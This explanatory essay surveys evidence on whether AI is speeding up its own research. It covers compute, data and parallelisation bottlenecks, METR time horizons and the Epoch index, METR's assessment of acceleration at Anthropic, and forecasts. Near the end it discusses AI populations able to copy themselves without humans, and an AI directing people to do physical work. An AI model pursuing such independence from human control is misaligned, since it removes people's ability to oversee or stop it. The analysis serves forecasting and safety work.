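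They then tested several sizes of the LSTM, the standard design in language modelling before 2017, and of the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If the gap kept widening at the same rate, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute at the scale of 2023 training runs.

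A second change, in how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data, contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. All other changes together contributed 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the progress, measured in doublings. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than leading models had in 2023, so the first change's factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. But the two changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the gap widens a quarter faster or slower.

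On this account, algorithms for training tiny models have improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from chips. Much of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may have come from training budgets, which grew about fourfold each year and increased the Transformer's advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for self-improving AI:

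C = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model, capability is C = T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles T to 200, capability rises to 40,000. A large team of AI researchers working with fixed compute would therefore soon stop making the models more capable, however good its ideas were.

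Real algorithms aren't as limited as this. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying chips. If their supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university researchers already do. It is unclear how many such methods remain. Methods that help only at large scale would also be hard to discover with fixed compute, because they can look unimpressive in small tests.

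Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is mostly sceptical about bottlenecks, but accepts that this one could "very plausibly" block an explosion driven by software alone. If algorithms improve half as fast when training compute stops growing, the return to research halves, which would lower Davidson and Houlden's central figure from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

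Companies will keep buying chips, partly with the money they earn from better models, but electricity, capital and local opposition may limit how many they can use. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some research can't go faster even with unlimited staff and chips. If an experiment takes three weeks and researchers need its result to design the next one, they can complete about 17 rounds a year. Extra researchers can run other experiments at the same time, but each round must still wait for the previous result.

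At any given time, only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and raising this limit is itself a research problem. The growth formula leaves the limit out. Its exponent λ allows for some duplicated work, but in the formula enough researchers can still make progress as fast as one likes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

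The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the limit makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than that number but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but won't make it keep rising.

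Copies of an AI model should be easier to organize than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot, but only once. A million identical researchers may also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

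Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and faster chips could shorten each experiment. Nobody has properly measured the limit on adding agents. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow shows that 10,000 agents can work on one mathematical problem, but not how much longer 1,000 would have taken. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

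### Better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count every gain that extra compute doesn't explain, including gains from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for much of the total, and compares two open models with almost identical designs, Llama 2 and the newer, much better Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions written for the purpose.

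People supply much of the best training data, which could limit the feedback. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning, and commission copies of websites and office software for AI to practise on. If progress depends on such data, a million AI researchers in a data centre might run out of things to learn from.

Millidge's essay argued from experience in the field and proposed a test, which was to train old and new designs on old and new data and see which made more difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this on a small scale. It combined published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy questions. Newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

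Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge, but it was bound to favour data over design. The models were small, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements in design need scale. The oldest recipe tested was for GPT-2, which is a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest improvement, the switch to Transformers. Patel and Han found that data and design together gave a gain of only 57 percent a year, far below the usual estimate of threefold, so their experiment misses much of what happens in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes may together explain most of the measured gains.

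AI could also speed up the work on data. Greenblatt told Patel and Han that many past gains came from changes that automated researchers could simply test, for example by filtering web pages in different ways and seeing which model does better. But filtering can only select from what people have already written, so to go further, AI has to create better material itself.

Forethought accepts that progress will be harder without human examples, but argues that it will still accelerate. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and the lack of examples makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months. Progress is slower, but each step is still shorter than the one before. This argument assumes that the slowdown stays at 50%. If good examples became harder to create as AI moved further beyond human experts, later steps would be slowed more, and progress might not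 accelerate.

Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI replaced the Transformer with a new method, the next model would have no such material to learn from, and might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. AI could write the material, though this would take some resources. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together made a software explosion take more than twice as long.

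### Easy gains first

AI might also run short of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People are slower but can reach every apple. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

apples left = h × e^(−human picking − robot picking) + (1 − h) × e^(−human picking)

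The first term covers the low apples, which both the robot and a person can pick, and the second covers the high ones. "Picking" is the money spent on a picker multiplied by how fast that picker finds apples per dollar. Suppose the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person. The table shows the apples that remain if a company spends all its money on either the robot or people.

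| Spending | Apples left by people | Apples left by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 75% |
| $3,000 | 74% | 62% |
| $5,000 | 61% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 37% | 60% |

The robot is the better choice at first but later becomes useless. The best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $1,800 into the robot and the rest into people, which leaves 29 percent. Running the robot twice as long doesn't help much, so an agent that does a week of human work can't do a second week's work just by running again. A better model can reach another batch of improvements, so progress comes in jumps, although frequent new models would make it look smooth.

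The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence for this pattern. By spring 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method devised by people, cut the time by 21 percent in one step, and companies have since used it to train very large models. Two of the contributions made with AI cut the time by 1.2 percent, by using a faster library routine, and 0.9 percent, by combining two operations.

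METR (2026) used the same contest to estimate the budget at which people become better value than agents. It put the cost of each further 1 percent improvement at very roughly $2,500 of human labour, which would make the larger of those two AI contributions worth about $3,000. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent in METR's test found cheap improvements quickly, then made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. That result comes from a single run in which the agent worked alone. Researchers normally use AI as a tool, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, and people who knew when to call on the agent might do better than people or the agent working separately.

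The range of problems AI can solve can grow quickly, so an improvement that one generation of models can't make may be easy for the next. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on how AI had solved about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest ones, with about six hundred still open. By September, OpenAI's agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

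The model also has a condition for self-sustaining progress. If the robot grows by eating apples, then, as with Yudkowsky's reactor, its growth will keep speeding up only if each gain in height brings enough new apples within reach for a larger gain. So the outcome depends on how many useful improvements lie just beyond the reach of present agents. Cunningham and Shetty don't estimate this number, and they call this part of their model a proof of concept.

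### Fast progress in only some areas

The number of easy gains probably differs from one part of AI development to another. Agents can try thousands of prompts or pieces of low-level code cheaply, because they find out at once whether a change worked. Testing a new way to train a large model is slow and expensive, so easy gains may be fewer in that area.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a spurt of progress that then stops. Suppose that an AI system has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up:

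1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Each fraction is the amount of resources required. In this example, both parts start at 0.5, and AI improves only the second.

| Improvement in second part | Cost of first part | Cost of second part | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.82 |
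| 100 times | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.98 |

If computing costs are split equally between two parts and AI can improve only the second, overall efficiency can never reach twice its starting level. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing costs. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in the second part raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once that part is ten times as efficient, another 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent. The feedback through the second part is then less than a fifth as strong, so a loop that was accelerating can easily fall below the threshold for acceleration. It would recover only if AI learned to improve the first part too.

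A model's abilities can also develop unevenly. AI might keep improving at speeding up training code and proving theorems while hardly improving at running a building site or planning a lawsuit. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter for the wider economy "broad". The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate without much change elsewhere. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, because work in software and mathematics is easy to check.

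Narrow progress might still spread. An AI system trying to score well on a research benchmark could discover a much better way of learning that would also help with other tasks. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well even when trained models don't. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's method worked for both games. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.

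Both methods still needed plenty of examples from each new field. AlphaZero could create its own by playing millions of games, but nobody can build millions of hospitals to see what goes wrong. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI finding methods that learn from far fewer examples. Forethought expects this to happen, partly because human brains show that it is possible.

### Hanson's and Chollet's objections

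Some of these disputes predate language models. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one small project could leave the rest of the world behind. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of this "local" explosion, in which a small team finds a big innovation in AI architecture and then improves its AI very quickly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that intelligence depends on having many fairly specific tools, and he expects it to improve through a lot of small advances, as industry and living organisms do. If so, there may be no single innovation big enough to put one team far ahead.

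The history of the Transformer counts against part of Hanson's view. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the progress they measured, counted in doublings, to that one change in architecture. But it didn't produce a local explosion. Google researchers published the design in 2017, other companies adopted it, and its advantage over earlier designs grew as the whole industry bought more chips. The work on data fits Hanson's view better, since companies have had to collect examples for one subject after another.

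The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment is what currently limits our intelligence. A better brain on its own would so achieve much less than Good or Yudkowsky expected. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep advancing at a linear pace, as other sciences do.

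The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in 2017. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. The reply calls this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. It also points out that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so a sudden rise in ability doesn't require recursive self-improvement.

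Language models have since supported Chollet's point about culture, because they got most of their knowledge from what people had written. But they also weaken his conclusion, because a model can absorb much of that writing in one training run and every copy then has that knowledge, whereas each person has to start again from birth. One model can also write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, though it does some of these much better than others, and this makes it harder to say that there is no general intelligence.

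Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck remains open. AI researchers do have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on how much that matters. Chollet's prediction of linear progress has held up less well, at least for algorithms, because their efficiency has been tripling each year, which is exponential growth. But research effort has probably been growing about as fast, so this doesn't show that AI could keep up the pace without more people and chips. Thorstad makes a related argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that Chalmers and Bostrom assumed rapid growth in intelligence without enough support. Researchers now have measurements, but their estimates of the return to research still fall on both sides of 1.

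## Whether AI capabilities are growing faster than before

If the feedback is strong, AI models should be improving faster than they used to. Checking this requires a scale that can measure both weak and strong models, which ordinary tests can't do. Models from 2020 would score near zero on a test that is hard for this year's models, and new models get nearly full marks on a test from 2020. To avoid this problem, researchers mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

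### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that each take people one to 30 seconds, and the hardest includes research problems on which experts can spend eight hours. METR gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

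Suppose a model completes 90 percent of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50 percent of those that take two hours, and 10 percent of those that take 24 hours. Its time horizon is two hours because it completes half of the tasks of that length, however long the model itself takes. On the same curve, it would complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 25 minutes.

The horizons in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column shows the doubling time implied by the change in horizon from the model in the row above.

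| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Newer estimates are closer to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The forecasting group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

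The last row of the table is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be eight months if the horizon was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66.

On a chart where each step up the vertical axis doubles the time horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time. An upward bend means the horizon is growing faster than exponentially, but not necessarily that research is speeding up. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take several new skills, while going from six-month to year-long projects may take hardly any. If so, a model that gained skills at a steady rate would still double its horizon faster and faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method. They can't say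 which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or even whether any finite horizon would.

The tasks are also neater than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score every task, few penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other people. Witkin also objects that the people who set the human times were a small and unrepresentative sample. METR itself found that people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known coding test. Naam estimates that models reach 80 percent success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while benchmark trends predict tasks more than 30 times as long. These criticisms mostly concern how capable models are. They bear on how fast models are improving only if the gap between tests and real work is changing, and Naam argues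 that it has been growing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index works somewhat like a chess rating, which lets you compare two players who have never met if they have played some of the same opponents. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), gives the formula for a closely related mathematics index, which treats each question separately:

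chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If the index rises in a straight line, the odds of solving a given problem therefore grow by the same factor every year.

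By convention, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is a twentieth of the gap between them, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10 percent more capable than one that scores 150. Whether two gains count as equal depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as with IQ. A different curve could fit the same test results and turn a straight trend into a bent one. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which needn't mean twice as much useful ability.

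The two scales agree fairly well. According to Naam, a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. By Naam's rule, these rates correspond to one doubling every seven and a half months before that date and one every four months after it, close to the figures for METR's tasks. But both scales rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they could share a bias.

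### The change in 2024

Epoch AI tested for a break in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the capabilities of later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than choosing the curve that fits all the points best, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

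A single straight line predicted progress less accurately than some alternatives on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't say exactly how fast progress had become or whether it was still speeding up.

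The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. There were also too few early results to detect a modest change.

This acceleration is poor evidence that AI is improving itself. It began in 2024, before Claude Code existed, when AI helped researchers much less than it does now. People had found a new way to train models that worked very well on problems with checkable answers.

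Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169. In November 2025, Epoch AI had given Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154. A gain of 20 points in a year is well above the trend, but Gemini 3 Pro's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 152 to 158, so the true gain could have been as small as 16.

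### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that companies use internally, which can be months ahead of those they sell. METR included internal models in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of the evidence it saw. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

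METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the index. hugobowne's online summary, *Epoch AI*, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

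Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's use of unreleased models. There were three recent ones, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the calculation. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed. The estimate may be too high because the index favours checkable tasks or Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes missed gains that matter in practice.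 According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers risks from AI, METR noted that mathematics scores had not begun rising much faster even while AI was solving famous open problems.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but it had been adding compute in earlier years too. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. As 80,000 Hours explains, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

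This fits what Anthropic wrote about Claude Mythos Preview in April, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If Anthropic was right, people caused at least part of the early rise, and the 80 percent figure applies only to what was sustaining the faster pace by the autumn.

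Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine METR's two estimates and conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of that size requires a labour uplift of about 3.7, more than twice the 1.55 that Greenblatt had estimated for the spring.

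In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported far larger gains, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By the same formula, a real twelvefold gain would have made overall progress about three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

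Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the full report of about 100 pages. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing parts, including how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

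The 80 percent figure is therefore an expert judgement that nobody outside METR can reproduce. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts METR's data but fits a different trend to them. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His result is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company's total compute can grow smoothly while the size of its best model increases in steps.

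The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but it would mean that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can judge his reply.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that is behind can improve unusually fast for a while, because copying competitors' methods is easier than discovering new ones. Naam found that Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead, while the pace of the field as a whole had changed little. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for this effect in public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right. Fable 5.2's record is also hard to explain as catching up, since a company already in the lead has no competitor ahead of it to copy.

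Another possible cause is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that this seems to explain much of the acceleration but left open how much came from AI. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's 80 percent, and settling the matter would require the redacted breakdown of progress by cause.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. By that point, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data.

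Anthropic's statement was literally correct, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. According to AP, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Six months before its assessment, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate a lot before AI fully automated it.

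On 10 November, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The filing is therefore a very well-informed forecast, but it doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

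### A one-time gain or a continuing one

Suppose a company used to gain 14 points a year and gained 28 last year. It may have trained one unusually large model that added an extra 14 points. It may have moved to a steady pace of 28 points a year. Or its pace may have been rising by 30 percent every quarter. The table shows the total gain in each case.

| Time since the change | Old pace | One large jump | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
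|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 18 months | 21 | 35 | 42 | 58 |
| 2 years | 28 | 42 | 56 | 109 |

After a year, the totals are the same. The quarterly gains would differ, but a single model's score is often uncertain by several points, which is enough to hide the pattern. METR's data cover about one year since the change.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate while each of its parts grows at a steady one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at a steady tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

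In the formula from the economics of research, improvements get harder to find, so a single gain in research speed accelerates progress only temporarily. The table leaves this out. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling each year and β is 1. If a new tool doubles the speed of research once, the pace of software progress doubles at first, then falls to 1.2 times the old pace after one year and 1.06 times after two. To keep the pace doubled, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, assuming a return to research of 1. For similar reasons, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising.

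If Anthropic's pace has been double for a year, AI's help has probably been growing the whole time. That doesn't mean the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company was also adding staff, chips and money. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of software progress and then stops raising it, while with a strength of 1.1 the pace passes through the same doubling and keeps rising.

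Another year of scores would help to tell these explanations apart. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the fast growth in time horizons would end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly shifting compute into reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced reasoning models, and they can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their budgets. If progress slows then, the recent pace was mostly a one-time gain, but if the pace keeps rising, the feedback is a better explanation.

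The best evidence would come from a period when a company's staff and compute grew more slowly while its models kept improving faster. Companies rarely slow their spending, so researchers may have to rely on how uplift changes with capability. By the earlier estimate, the loop sustains itself if each index point adds about 15 percent to research effort, and the average so far has been 9 percent or less. Lifland and colleagues argue that recent points must have added more than earlier ones, which would bring the loop closer to the threshold.

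Some of these data may soon exist. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish assessments without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how well its models over time predict text after the first stage of training, and has asked other companies to do the same. Figures from other companies would show whether the acceleration is limited to one company and to tasks with checkable answers.

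### Forecasts and what happened

In its August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked forecasters whether the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Experts gave it a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 8 percent. The pace of progress at one company has since roughly doubled, with three years to go. The 8 percent estimate now looks low, though a tripling isn't certain.

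People who follow the subject closely were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Less than three months before METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a less than 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

A year earlier, the group had instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was only about 65 percent as fast as their scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. They now put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the first compares the level of many separate measures with the scenario, while the second compares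 the speed-up from AI at a single company.

The group now forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The table shows how their methods differ.

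| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Other forecasts give later dates. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In February 2026, before most of the recent evidence appeared, Kwa's simpler model predicted that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development around 2032. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are reacting too strongly to METR's report.

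The agreement between the methods in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate. The February 2027 date is especially sensitive to which speed-ups the model's runs must match. A 1.7-fold speed-up was very unlikely in the full model, so keeping only the runs that reach it selects those with the most extreme assumptions. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the expected date moved later. If Ord is right that Anthropic's progress was only 1.4 times as fast, most of those runs shouldn't have been selected.

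## What machines would need to live without people

A superhuman AI researcher would still depend on people for electricity and chips. In a January 2026 essay, *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra of METR defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

To keep running without people, a population of machines would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. It would also have to expand, which it could do at first by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those gains ran out, it would need more chips, and therefore more quartz, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

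The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. AI might be able to build and maintain power stations with robots while electricity companies still used human crews. If everyone then died, the AI might not get enough robots to the power stations before the grid failed. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would rush to automate.

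Machines can make a sector far more productive and still be unable to run it without people. Cotra gives the example of farming in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Farms would probably yield well over 90 percent less without modern machines, but they would yield nothing without people, because the machines would stand idle in the fields. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people, and says no major sector has reached it.

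### Working alone, earning money and managing people

Working without supervision does not make an agent self-sufficient, because it can still need people for everything physical. For example, the OpenAI agents that worked on the equations of fluid flow ran on hardware that people had built and could repair.

An AI system could also earn enough to pay for its own computing and keep running for as long as people were willing to sell it computing time. But if everyone died, it couldn't use its money to buy parts such as cooling pumps.

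An AI could also direct people to do the physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he can imagine an AI making all of a society's important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. Such an AI would be very powerful but would still need people to keep it working.

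### Shops and vending machines

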